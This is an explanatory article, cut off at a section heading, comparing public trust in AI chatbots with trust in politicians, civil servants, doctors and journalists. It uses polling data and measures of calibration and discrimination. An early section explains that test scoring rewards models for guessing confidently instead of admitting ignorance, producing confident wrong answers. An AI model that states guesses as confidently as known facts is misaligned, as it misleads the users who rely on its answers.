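# Public trust in AI chatbots compared with human institutions, and whether that trust is deserved

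## What does it mean to trust a chatbot, and when is trust calibrated?

Public trust in AI chatbots is the willingness of ordinary people to accept, or act on, the answers of programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Pollsters measure it, often alongside trust in politicians, doctors, scientists, journalists or clergy. Whether people are right to trust any of these sources is a separate question. The answer depends partly on how often each source is right, which has to be tested using questions with known answers. "Trust" also covers several different things, most of which are not measured in units that can be compared with an accuracy rate.

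A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. It runs on a language model, a statistical system that a company first fits to an enormous body of text and then adjusts to give more useful answers. In the first stage, the model learns which strings of words are likely. It learns spelling well because spelling follows patterns. But no pattern predicts a private person's birthday, and if the date appears once or never in the training text, the model can still produce a plausible sentence with the wrong date. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper also uses mathematical analysis to estimate a minimum rate for such errors. If a fifth of the birthdays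 in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage should get at least roughly a fifth of birthdays wrong.

The second stage could in principle train this habit away. Kalai and colleagues argue that it survives because of how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that admits ignorance. The model then words its guesses as confidently as its correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reports that even frontier models still make confident errors on simple factual questions when they have no search engine or other tool. Search helps a good deal, but the system still needs some signal of its own uncertainty to decide when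 to search and how much weight to give the pages it retrieves.

### Ability, goodwill and integrity

The most widely used definition of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor that party. The part about monitoring suits chatbots rather well, because people often ask them questions whose answers they cannot easily check.

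Mayer and colleagues trace trust to three beliefs about the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in a particular domain, so it can make sense to trust an engineer with a calculation but not with an important customer. Benevolence is wanting to do the truster good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is holding to principles that the truster finds acceptable. A party can have one of these and lack another. In their example, a kind mentor who does not understand the company can seriously harm a protégé's career, while an able and principled mentor with no attachment to the protégé may use the protégé's admission of mistakes for the company's benefit. Predictability alone is not enough for trust either. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, and employees keep bad news from that boss.

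This makes it hard to compare trust in chatbots with trust in institutions. Someone may doubt a politician's goodwill and a chatbot's ability, but a general question about trust produces only a single number for each, without the reasons. Accuracy tests mainly measure ability. A chatbot that gets nearly everything right could still come from a company whose interests differ from the user's, and a medical exam score would not reveal that.

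Some philosophers doubt that people can trust a machine, rather than merely rely on it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains the distinction with an example from Katherine Hawley. If I count on you to bring lunch but you have made no commitment to do so, I merely rely on you, as I might rely on a chair. If you have made a commitment, I can reasonably feel betrayed when no lunch appears. A chatbot has no motives and makes no commitments, so on this view people can only rely on it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) replies that users may experience the relationship as one of trust even when they know they are dealing with a machine, and that trust in a machine can derive from trust in the people who built or checked it. *Caveat usor* (2023) argues instead that some trust is simply an unquestioning attitude, in which people stop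 asking whether the thing is doing its job.

The derived kind of trust seems the most useful here because it attributes goodwill only to those who can have it. Trusting a source then means being willing to accept what it says, or to act on it, because one expects it to be competent and well-intentioned. When the source is a program, the intentions are those of its makers. The philosophical dispute makes little difference to measuring overtrust, since a person who "merely relies" on a chatbot still expects it to be right some share of the time.

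### The answer, the tool and the company

A person may trust a single answer, the chatbot in general, or the company behind it, and can trust one without trusting the others. Someone might think a chatbot is excellent on cooking, doubt its claim that a certain mushroom is edible, and distrust its maker with personal data. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed research on pilots, plant operators and other users of automatic systems, and found that people make such distinctions. When one automatic controller in a plant developed a fault, operators lost trust in that controller but not in similar ones that worked independently. Lee and See also found no reliable link between people's general trust in institutions or human nature and their trust in specific partners. A low opinion of technology companies is therefore poor evidence of whether someone will trust a particular answer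 from a chatbot.

What people do with an answer varies just as much. If a chatbot tells a user that an expense is tax-deductible, the user may believe it and do nothing, rely on it by claiming the deduction, or hand over the decision by letting the chatbot complete and file the whole return without reading it. Each step raises the stakes and leaves fewer chances to catch an error.

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. In their account, whether trust leads to reliance also depends on workload, time pressure, the effort of using the system, and people's confidence in their own skill. One study in their review found that people rejected automated aids more often than human ones, even though they said they preferred the automated aids. Mayer and colleagues note that people also cooperate with parties they distrust when they have no alternative, so a patient who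 cannot get a doctor's appointment may follow a chatbot's advice despite distrusting it. Survey answers about trust therefore cannot be used as a measure of reliance, or usage figures as a measure of trust.

### Trust in the trustworthy

In the talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that we should aim for more trust in the trustworthy and less in the untrustworthy. Much public discussion assumes that more trust would be better, which she calls "a stupid aim". She wants people to judge whether a given person is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand, where being reliable means doing what one agreed to do. The clients of the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted someone who didn't deserve it. In a lecture on auditing, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill gives an example of the opposite error, that of parents who refused the measles,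 mumps and rubella vaccine and so exposed children to measles. She also warns against inferring trustworthiness from popularity, since fifty thousand people who buy a biscuit can be wrong.

Lee and See reached nearly the same position from engineering. Their advice to designers begins "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, failed to step in after a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Trust can also fall short of the system's capability, which they call distrust. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

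They add two refinements, resolution and specificity, that matter more for chatbots than they did for paper mills. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. Someone with poor resolution trusts an excellent system and a mediocre one about equally. Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function or moment. A pump controller has one job, whereas a chatbot will answer questions about tax law, drug doses and medieval poetry in the same tone but with unequal success. Its maker may also replace the underlying model, so trust that was once well placed can become too high or too low.

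### Measuring the gap

To turn these ideas into numbers, let reliability mean how often a source is right on a given kind of question, measured against known answers. Suppose a user sees N answers from a chatbot, R of them right and E of them wrong, and states for each one a probability c that it is right. The calibration gap is the accuracy the user expects minus the accuracy the chatbot has:

**gap = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N − R / N**

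A positive gap is overtrust and a negative gap is undertrust. The gap says nothing about whether the user's doubts fall on the right answers or the wrong ones. For that one needs a measure of discrimination, the ability to tell a source's right answers from its wrong ones. Pair every right answer with every wrong answer, which makes R × E pairs. Let W be the number of pairs in which the user gave the right answer more confidence, and T the number of ties:

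**discrimination = (W + T/2) / (R × E)**

A score of 1 means that every right answer got more confidence than every wrong one, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Statisticians call this measure the area under the curve, or AUC. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) applied it to people's confidence in chatbot answers in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They use "calibration gap" to mean the difference between users' confidence and the model's internal confidence, so their gap figures don't measure the gap defined by the formula above.

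An invented example shows why both measures are necessary. A chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Tom has 80% confidence in every answer, while Maria has 95% confidence in each right answer and 20% in each wrong one. Her average confidence is also 80% (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 20), so neither has a gap, even though only Maria's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Ines and Paul have gaps of opposite kinds.

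| User | Confidence in the 80 right answers | Confidence in the 20 wrong answers | Calibration gap | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Maria | 95% | 20% | 0 | 1 |
| Ines | 95% | 95% | +15 points | 0.5 |
| Paul | 70% | 30% | −18 points | 1 |

Suppose each of them looks up any answer that seems more likely wrong than right. Maria looks up 20 answers and catches all 20 errors. Tom looks up nothing and accepts all 20 errors. If he became more cautious, he would have to check all 100 answers, because he can't tell which ones are more likely to be wrong. Paul trusts the chatbot far too little on average but still catches every error, so he is a safer user than Tom despite the larger gap between his average trust and the chatbot's accuracy.

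Expected calibration error, a stricter measure of calibration that Steyvers and colleagues also use, groups answers by the confidence they received, takes the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages these differences, weighted by group size. Tom scores a perfect 0. Maria scores 8 points, since all of her 95% answers were right and none of her 20% answers were. Tom is therefore better calibrated, even though Maria is the better person to ask for help. Calibration helps Tom decide whether to consult this chatbot at all or use another source that is right 90% of the time. Once he has the chatbot's answers, he needs discrimination to tell which ones are right.

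An overall gap of zero between expected and actual accuracy can also hide two large gaps. Suppose a chatbot is right on 95% of history questions and 65% of legal questions, in equal numbers, and a user expects 80% on both. The average gap is zero, but the user undertrusts the chatbot by 15 points on history and overtrusts it by 15 points on law. Overtrusting it on law is probably the more harmful mistake.

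Chatbots could only partly solve Tom's problem by flagging their own doubtful answers, because models have a milder version of the same weakness. Yona and colleagues collected published discrimination scores, which measure how well a model's internal confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. On realistic factual questions, the scores mostly lay between 0.70 and 0.85, though the models tested are now old. They then simulated a well-calibrated model that errs on 25% of questions and scores 0.71. To reduce its errors to 5%, it would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With a score of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28%. At those scores, honest hedging would give users some useful information but could not identify every error. How well people do in practice has to be tested experimentally.

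### Trusting the wrong source more

Most people choose between sources, so what often counts is comparative trust, how much a person trusts one source relative to another on the same question. It goes wrong when someone trusts source A over source B on questions where B is the more reliable. One can call this comparative miscalibration, and it occurs when

**gap of A − gap of B > reliability of B − reliability of A > 0**

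In another invented example, a chatbot answers 80% of a set of medical questions correctly and a doctor answers 90%. A patient who expects 85% from the chatbot and 75% from the doctor overtrusts the chatbot by only 5 points but undertrusts the doctor by 15, and so chooses the less accurate source. Another patient, who expects 95% from the chatbot and 99% from the doctor, overtrusts both but still chooses the more accurate one. Knowing that people overtrust chatbots is therefore not enough to tell whether they would do better to consult someone else. If the accuracy figures were reversed, the first patient would be right to prefer the chatbot.

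### Why "58% trust it" is not an accuracy estimate

Suppose 58% of people in a poll trust a chatbot, and the chatbot answers 80% of the questions on a test correctly. The 22-point difference doesn't measure how much the public undertrusts the chatbot, because the first figure is a share of people and the second is a share of answers.

Three towns could each report that 58% of residents trust a chatbot, even though their trust is not equally well calibrated. Everyone in the first town might expect the chatbot to be right 80% of the time, everyone in the second 60%, and everyone in the third 95%, with 58% of residents in each town considering that good enough to say they trust it. If the chatbot's measured accuracy is 80%, the towns' calibration gaps (expected minus measured accuracy) are 0, −20 and +15 percentage points.

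The poll question may concern honesty rather than accuracy. O'Neill cites a 2007 survey by the British pollster Ipsos MORI in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said so of journalists. An honest doctor can still misdiagnose a patient. O'Neill also complains more generally that pollsters ask people whether they trust a profession, usually without specifying what they would be trusting it to do.

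Asking the same people the same question about two sources is more informative, because the answers suggest which one they trust more. But respondents may hold a doctor to a higher standard than a chatbot, which would lower the share who say they trust the doctor without changing how accurate they expect the doctor to be. To compare trust with reliability directly, a survey would have to ask something like "Out of 100 questions like these, how many would the chatbot answer correctly?", and researchers would then have to test the chatbot on those questions.

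## Do people trust chatbots more than politicians and officials?

The most quoted answer comes from the Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys about AI that the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit research lab, ran about every two months in 2025. In one round, 58% of participants said they trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, while 28% said the same of elected officials. Later accounts turned this into the stronger claim that 58% of people trust chatbots *more than* their representatives. A 2026 poll with a sounder sample of American adults asked about information and found nearly the opposite, with chatbots ranking last of 15 sources of information about government, behind federal agencies and the president.

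These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the two surveys asked different people about different kinds of trust. The answer also depends on whether the comparison is with politicians, who get low trust ratings in most surveys, or with civil servants and official procedures, which usually get higher ones.

### How the Global Dialogues work

For each round, Prolific, a company that finds people for online studies, recruits about 1,000 participants from 50 to 70 countries. The company describes its method in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025). It sets a quota for each world region according to population, so a region with 8.5% of the world's people supplies 8.5% of the sample. It also balances the sample by sex and country in regions where it has many members, but where it has few, anyone from the region can join until the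 places are filled.

Participants then join a session on Remesh, a platform for large online discussions. Sessions last 15 to 60 minutes, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*. Participants answer fixed questions, explain their views in their own words and vote on what others wrote, while software translates between seven languages.

The trust questions covered one actor at a time. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, participants said how much they trusted or distrusted chatbots to act in their best interests, and answered the same question about faith and community leaders. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, this question is more about benevolence than ability. Participants' reasons fit that reading. Project Liberty's *Five AI paradoxes* (2026), a newsletter whose writers talked to the researchers, reports that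 people often said a chatbot has no agenda, no ambition and no obvious reason to mislead them. Someone could trust a chatbot in this sense and still expect a tax official to know the tax rules better.

The comparison also favours chatbots for a reason that has little to do with their merits. People who dislike one chatbot can switch to another or stop using them, so "your chatbot" is usually one that someone has chosen to keep. People cannot switch representatives so easily, and nearly half the electorate may have voted against theirs.

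### What the 58% measures

Several versions of the figure have circulated. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* appears to be the earliest account that pairs it with a figure for politicians. It reports the fourth round, which had 1,052 participants from 68 countries. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, which summarizes seven rounds with more than 6,000 participants, uses the "more than" wording. Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, has published another set of figures.

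| Account | Trust chatbots | Trust elected representatives | Form of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech and Social Cohesion | 58% | 28% | Two separate ratings |
| Banks | 58% | 30% | Two separate ratings |
| Agnew | 56.6% (15.5% distrust them) | Not given | Separate ratings |
| Collective Intelligence Project, 2025 Index | 55% | Not given | "58% trust chatbots more than" representatives |

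The first version is very probably correct. According to the published descriptions of the trust questions, people rated each actor separately, and in two accounts 58% is the share who trust chatbots, with a much lower figure for politicians. It would be quite a coincidence if the share who trust chatbots more than politicians were also 58%. More likely, someone shortened "58% trust chatbots, compared with 28% for elected officials" and changed its meaning in doing so.

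The two claims can be far apart. Suppose that x% of participants trust both their chatbot and elected officials. Then the share who trust their chatbot but not elected officials is

**58 − x, where x lies between 0 and 28**

so it could be anything from 30% to 58%. If trusting one had nothing to do with trusting the other, x would be about 16 and the share about 42%. It would reach 58% only if nobody who trusts a chatbot also trusts elected officials. One could count more generously and include, say, people who are neutral about chatbots but strongly distrust politicians, and the total might then pass 58%. But that would require matching each person's two answers, and the Index does not describe any such count.

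None of this contradicts the weaker claim that more people in the sample trust chatbots than trust politicians. Tech and Social Cohesion understates the gap by writing that "thirty percent more people" trust their chatbot. The difference is 30 percentage points, so about twice as many people trust chatbots as trust politicians.

The *Snapshot* claims in its first heading that people trust chatbots more than their elected representatives, but the text below cites a question about whether AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than their government representatives. Only 37% or 38% agreed with that in the 2025 rounds, though the share rose slightly from round to round.

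CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026) reports that a later round asked participants directly whether an AI system or a person would weigh their interests more fairly in a decision affecting daily life. Almost 40% chose the AI and about 31% the person. This question comes closer to measuring comparative trust than the separate ratings do, and it reduces AI's lead from 30 points to about 9. However, it mentioned "a person", not a politician, so the smaller lead may just mean that people think better of other people in general than of politicians.

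The evidence on civil servants is thinner. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* ranks chatbots above civil servants, corporations and faith leaders in trust, and below only family doctors and public research institutions. The summary gives no percentage for civil servants, so the lead could be large or trivial.

### How far the sample represents the world

The Index's participants are an opt-in sample, made up of people who have signed up to take online surveys, so the Index is generous in calling them "a representative sample of the globe". The Collective Intelligence Project is more careful in a post about the ninth round, which had 1,103 participants from 69 countries. The post says that participants need reliable internet access and tend to be urban and digitally engaged, and that 67% of them are under 35. Such people probably use chatbots more than other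 people do.

*The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) compares the survey's first seven rounds with world population figures. Evan Hadfield works at the Collective Intelligence Project and Andrew Konya at Remesh, so this is frank self-criticism. The balance between men and women was nearly perfect, and the balance between continents was good. But for groups defined by country, sex and age together, about two-thirds of the sample would have had to be in different groups to match the world's population. Some of that mismatch is unavoidable, since 1,000 people cannot fill some 2,700 groups in the right proportions. Rural people were also underrepresented, because online surveys reach few of them.

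Researchers can correct for this by weighting. If a group makes up a share q of the population but only a share p of the sample, each of its members counts q/p times. A group with 10% of the population and 1% of the sample would count tenfold, and a few unusual answers from its members could then move the overall result. Statisticians express the cost as a design effect, the number by which one must divide the sample size to find how large a random sample would be equally precise:

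**design effect = q₁²/p₁ + q₂²/p₂ + … + q_K²/p_K**

where K is the number of groups. For country, sex and age, Hadfield and Konya found an average design effect of about 3. After a further deduction for participants whom they couldn't match to a population group, a typical round of 1,075 people was worth a random sample of only 189. By the usual formula, the margin of error on a percentage near 50 then grows from about 3 points to about 7. For country and urban or rural residence, the effective sample was only about 96, which gives a margin of about 10 points.

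A 30-point gap between chatbots and politicians is well outside margins of error like these, but smaller differences are not. An earlier Collective Intelligence Project post put trust in chatbots at 50% in a round of about 1,058 people, and the differences between 50%, 55% and 58% are little evidence of a trend. Weighting also can't correct for the ways a young programmer in Nairobi who answers surveys for money may think differently from other Kenyans of the same age and sex. The Global Dialogues are decent evidence that internet users in many countries think better of chatbots than of politicians, but much weaker evidence of what the world's population thinks.

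### Information about government in the United States

American adults gave chatbots far lower marks in AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026). AP-NORC is a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. USAFacts, a nonprofit that publishes government data, paid for the poll. AP-NORC interviewed 1,036 adults between July 29 and August 10, 2026. It used a probability sample, which selects people at random, so people who rarely go online could also be chosen. The response rate was only about 10%, which leaves room for bias, but people could not volunteer to take part.

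In one question, people said how much they trusted information about the government from each of 15 sources. In another, they said how often various things are "based on factual information". The table shows the answers about chatbots and about government.

| | A great deal or quite a bit | A moderate amount | Only a little or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust in information about the government** | | | |
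| AI chatbots | 7% | 22% | 71% |
| Federal agencies | 11% | 33% | 54% |
| The president | 15% | 21% | 63% |
| State government | 16% | 35% | 48% |

| | Always or often | Sometimes | Rarely or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Based on factual information** | | | |
| Results from AI chat programs | 16% | 43% | 41% |
| Policymakers' decisions | 10% | 50% | 40% |

Chatbots came last in the first question, though the share of Americans with high trust in them was only four points lower than for federal agencies, which is about the poll's margin of error. But 71 percent had little or no trust in chatbots, 17 points more than for federal agencies, so comparing only the high-trust shares understates how much more Americans distrust chatbots.

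Chatbots seem to do better on the second question, since 16% thought their results were always or often factual and only 10% said so of policymakers' decisions. But almost identical shares chose "rarely or never", 41% for chatbots and 40% for policymakers. The question also means something different in each case. A chatbot's answer consists of information that can be true or false, whereas a policymaker's decision can ignore the facts without anyone lying, or follow them and still be a bad decision. The higher figure for chatbots therefore doesn't show that people expect them to be more truthful than policymakers.

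Respondents trusted official sources much more than AI on two other questions in the poll. Nineteen percent said they would be extremely or very likely to consider information factual if federal agencies had verified it, compared with 9% if an AI bot or agent had. On the outcome of the November 2026 midterm elections, 34% had high trust in government certifications of the results and 15% in AI-powered search results. Politicians came much closer to AI search. Seventeen percent had high trust in President Donald Trump and 19% in Democratic candidates and their campaigns. AI search differed from the Democrats mainly in the share of people with little or no trust, which was 58% for AI search, 48% for the Democrats and 60% for Trump. Americans appear to distinguish between an official procedure and a politician who wants to win.

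Trust in officials can change a lot even when trust in chatbots does not. In its press release on the poll, AP-NORC (2026) reports that the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between. Many Democrats could therefore have come to trust a chatbot more than a federal agency without their trust in the chatbot rising at all. AI did also gain some trust. The share of adults who were not very or not at all confident that information from chatbots or AI search is reliable and factual fell from 64% to 49%, although only 9% were extremely or very confident in 2026.

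Other American surveys put AI ahead of government or parties. In a November 2025 poll of 1,501 adults by the communications firm Proof Strategies, 37% trusted AI searches to provide reliable information, compared with 31% who trusted information from the US government, according to GovTech's *Do Americans trust AI more than they trust the government?*. A University of South Carolina tracking survey from August 2025 found more confidence in AI tools than in political parties. Neither result refutes AP-NORC's, because AI searches may include links to ordinary web pages, and political parties are much easier to outrank than official sources. AP-NORC's result is the better guide to whether Americans prefer a chatbot to a federal agency as a source on government, because its survey used a probability sample and asked a more specific question.

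### Politicians do worse than the institutions they run

AI recently overtook politicians in the Irish Veracity Index, a survey of whom people trust to tell the truth. AI rose from 24% in 2024 to 29% in 2025, while politicians fell from 27% to 23%. Sampling error may explain part of these small shifts. The survey was conducted by telephone, not through an online panel, so AI's lead over politicians is not limited to samples of keen internet users. Most Irish people still did not trust AI to tell the truth.

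This survey supports the claim that the Irish trust AI more than politicians, but not that they trust AI more than their political institutions. Ireland's official statistics office, the CSO, found in 2025 that 45.9% of people trusted the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, 43.8% trusted the national government and 64.2% trusted the civil service. The CSO asked about trust in organisations, not about telling the truth, so one set of figures can't be subtracted from the other. But the contrast between 23% for politicians and 45.9% for the parliament they sit in suggests that answers depend heavily on whether the question names politicians or an institution.

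The same pattern holds across richer countries. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, surveyed people in 33 of its member countries for *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026). On average, 40% had high or moderately high trust in their national government, and 43% had low or no trust. People tended to trust the police, the courts, local government and the civil service significantly more. In the Global Dialogues, trust in elected representatives was 28% or 30%, well below the OECD average for national governments, though the countries and questions differed between the two surveys.

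This makes chatbots' ranking above civil servants the most surprising result from Global Dialogues, and the one that most needs repeating in a probability sample. Chatbots could outrank politicians mostly because people trust politicians so little, but to outrank civil servants as well, they must be trusted in their own right.

### Trusting the answer and handing over the decision

People can trust what a chatbot says about a policy without wanting it to choose the policy. In the ninth round of the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues, 36.6% of respondents agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. But when asked how they would most like their communities to make decisions, only 3.7% chose an AI that would decide for them, while 49.7% chose an AI that would help them understand the issues but leave the decision to them.

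Only 8.4% of participants wanted another person to decide on their behalf, so those who rejected AI rule were partly rejecting rule by anyone. They may have been thinking of a neighbourhood meeting more than a parliament, where some delegation is unavoidable. Someone who believes AI would outperform the current representatives may still prefer better representatives, or a vote on the matter.

The project tested whether doubts about accuracy explained the resistance by asking participants to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, and then asking where it should never have the final say. Even so, 70.6% said AI should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules that everyone lives under. One participant explained that humans should make the decision because it affects them, and at least 45% of every demographic group agreed. Greater accuracy would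 not resolve this objection, because it concerns who has the right to decide.

People were more open to AI in supporting roles, and the role mattered a good deal:

| Use of AI in community decisions | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Help me understand the issues while I decide | 49.7% |
| Write my arguments for me | 30.6% |
| Represent my arguments | 26.6% |
| Identify common ground that becomes the basis for new policy or rules | 13.5% |
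| Attend a meeting in my place | 9.5% |
| Decide on my behalf | 3.7% |

The questions behind these figures were worded differently, so the exact order means little, but support drops sharply as the AI moves from advising a citizen to replacing one. For decisions about local taxes or spending, 47.8% wanted an AI to assist them and 28.0% a human. That question was about assistance, so it doesn't support CleanTechnica's reading of such figures, which was that people would let an AI agent set tax policy and issue building permits. The 3.7% is a much better guide to how many people want the AI to decide.

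The line between help and delegation may not be stable, however. The project warns that delegation could become the default, and 33.0% already preferred a quick answer from an AI that applies existing rules over a longer meeting in person. A busy person who accepts an AI's summary of the options, and then its draft argument, still makes the final decision but has perhaps delegated most of the work leading up to it. But Project Liberty reports that the share of Global Dialogues participants willing to let AI act autonomously fell from roughly 30% to just over 22% within a year, so greater familiarity has not yet made people more willing to delegate.

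In national surveys by the TrustTracker research team, respondents in the UK and Japan also resisted handing democratic decisions to machines. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?*, the team's article, grew out of a UK dispute over members of parliament who used ChatGPT to draft their speeches. But a 2019 poll by IE University in Spain found that about a quarter of Europeans favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. Such a system was largely imaginary then, three years before ChatGPT appeared, so their answers probably reflected their opinion of politicians more than any experience with AI.

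In September 2025, Albania gave an AI called Diella the title of minister and responsibility for public procurement. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) describes Diella as an actual chatbot, not a human minister for AI. The prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a remedy for corruption in public tenders. That appeals to a belief participants in the Global Dialogues also expressed, that a machine has no interests of its own. But the government chose to make the appointment, so it is not evidence that Albanians trust a chatbot more than a human minister.

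## Do people trust chatbots more than doctors, scientists and journalists?

People generally trust chatbots less than doctors, scientists and journalists. In the available surveys, doctors and scientists lead chatbots by a wide margin. Journalists lead by less, and on a few questions they are about level with chatbots. Participants in the Global Dialogues also ranked chatbots below family doctors and public research institutions. Yet about a third of American adults now ask chatbots about their health, even though most of these users don't consider the answers highly accurate. It helps explain this that people want other things from a source besides accuracy.

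### Accurate, convenient and easy to understand

The fullest comparison for medicine comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation. *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026) reports its October 2025 survey of a probability sample of 5,111 adults. Pew asked how often people got health information from each of seven sources. Everyone who used a source, even rarely, then rated the information they got from it. The last four columns of the table show the share of those users who answered "extremely" or "very", the top two of five answers.

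| Source of health information | Adults who use it at least sometimes | Accurate | Convenient | Easy to understand | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors and other providers | 85% | 65% | 49% | 55% | 52% |
| People with a similar health issue | 66% | 22% | 28% | 44% | 29% |
| Major health websites | 60% | 48% | 59% | 42% | 10% |
| News organisations and journalists | 46% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 4% |
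| Government health agencies | 45% | 25% | 23% | 22% | 6% |
| Social media | 36% | 7% | 40% | 30% | 11% |
| AI chatbots | 22% | 18% | 48% | 41% | 23% |

Chatbots match doctors on convenience and come fairly close on clarity, but they trail by 47 points on accuracy.

The 18% figure leaves out the 58% of chatbot users who chose "somewhat accurate". Including them raises the share who find chatbots accurate to 76%. Doctors lead either way, since only 4% of their patients rated their information "not too" or "not at all" accurate, compared with 23% of users for chatbots.

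People also rated only the sources they use. Nearly everyone gets health information from doctors, but about six in ten adults never get it from chatbots and so did not rate them. Those adults would probably have given chatbots lower ratings, so the gap across the whole population is probably wider than in the table. The 7% of adults who often get health information from chatbots are much more favourable, and 45% of them rated it highly accurate, but that is still 20 points below the rating doctors received from the people who use them.

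Chatbots scored slightly higher than journalists on health. Politics probably explains some of the difference, because among people who got health information from news organisations, 19% of Democrats but only 6% of Republicans called it highly accurate.

### Why a doubtful source can still be helpful

Respondents in a later Pew survey of 3,488 adults, from June 2026, rated chatbots on helpfulness instead of accuracy. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, report that 34% of adults used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. Of these users, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful and 5% unhelpful. Better chatbots or a different mix of users may explain some of the gap between this 47% and the earlier 18% for accuracy, but helpfulness and accuracy are also different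 qualities.

In the full results from the Pew Research Center (2026), 42% of people who use chatbots at all said they use them to learn more about a diagnosis from a doctor or other provider, and 39% to understand lab results. In those cases a professional has already supplied the facts, and the chatbot only has to explain them. A patient can find the explanation very helpful and still leave the medical judgement to the doctor. But 50% use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, which is the doctor's job, and relying on a "somewhat accurate" source is much riskier there.

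People also seem to expect different things from a clinic than from a chatbot. In the same survey, 80% of adults said a provider should tell them if AI is explaining their lab results, a task many of them use AI for at home.

### A diagnosis from AI or from a human expert

Separate ratings only suggest which of two sources people trust more, but in 2024 the University of Southern California asked its national probability panel to compare them directly. The question was "How much would you trust AI giving a health diagnosis?", and people could answer less than a human professional or expert, as much, more, or not sure. *Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence and the Effect of ChatGPT* (Sobolev and Sleboda, 2025) reports that 15.1% of 10,035 adults trusted AI as much or more. The other 84.9% includes people who answered "not sure" as well as those who trusted AI less. A press release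 from Baruch College (2025), where Sleboda works, gives the share who trusted AI as much or more as 17%.

The question was about AI in general, so some respondents may have been thinking of software that reads X-rays rather than chatbots. The survey is also dated. Only 24.3% of the panel had used a chatbot in 2024, whereas 51% of adults in Pew's June 2026 survey said they used one.

People who had used chatbots trusted AI more, though the difference is smaller than the study's headline statistic suggests. Their odds of trusting AI at least as much as a human expert were 90% higher than those of people who had never heard of chatbots or weren't sure. Odds are the share who trust divided by the share who don't, so if 10% of the second group trusted AI that much, their odds would be 10/90. The users' odds would then be 19/90, which corresponds to a share of about 17%.

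Sobolev and Sleboda also examined how 713 panel members reacted to a description of software that detects precancerous changes in images of the cervix. On a five-point scale, they agreed fairly strongly that it could help humanity (3.71), but their trust averaged only 3.18, barely above the midpoint, even though the description said that the software was accurate. Trust was more closely correlated with excitement about the software (0.70) than with feeling that they understood it (0.47), which suggests that their trust may be poorly calibrated.

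A newer poll by KFF (2026), a nonprofit that researches health policy, surveyed 1,343 adults in February and March. Among those who had used AI for health information in the past year, 65% said one reason was that they felt it was as reliable as what a provider would tell them, and 18% called this a major reason. These users made up 32% of adults, so the 65% is about 21% of all adults. That is not far from Sobolev and Sleboda's 15.1%, although KFF asked about information, not diagnosis.

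### Do people trust chatbots because they use them?

KFF found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health advice trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of people who had not. For mental health, the figures were 62% and 16%. Since 29% of adults had used AI for physical health advice, the physical health figures imply that roughly a third of all adults trust it for health information. Quoting only the 69% figure would therefore greatly overstate public trust.

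Sobolev and Sleboda suggest that familiarity may make people readier to accept medical AI. But people who already trust chatbots could easily be more likely to try them. And, as in the Global Dialogues, people who were disappointed with chatbots may have stopped using them. Each of these surveys measured use and trust at one point in time, so none can separate the three explanations. To do that, researchers would have to follow the same people over time or randomly assign some of them to use a chatbot.

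### Scientists and the checking of facts

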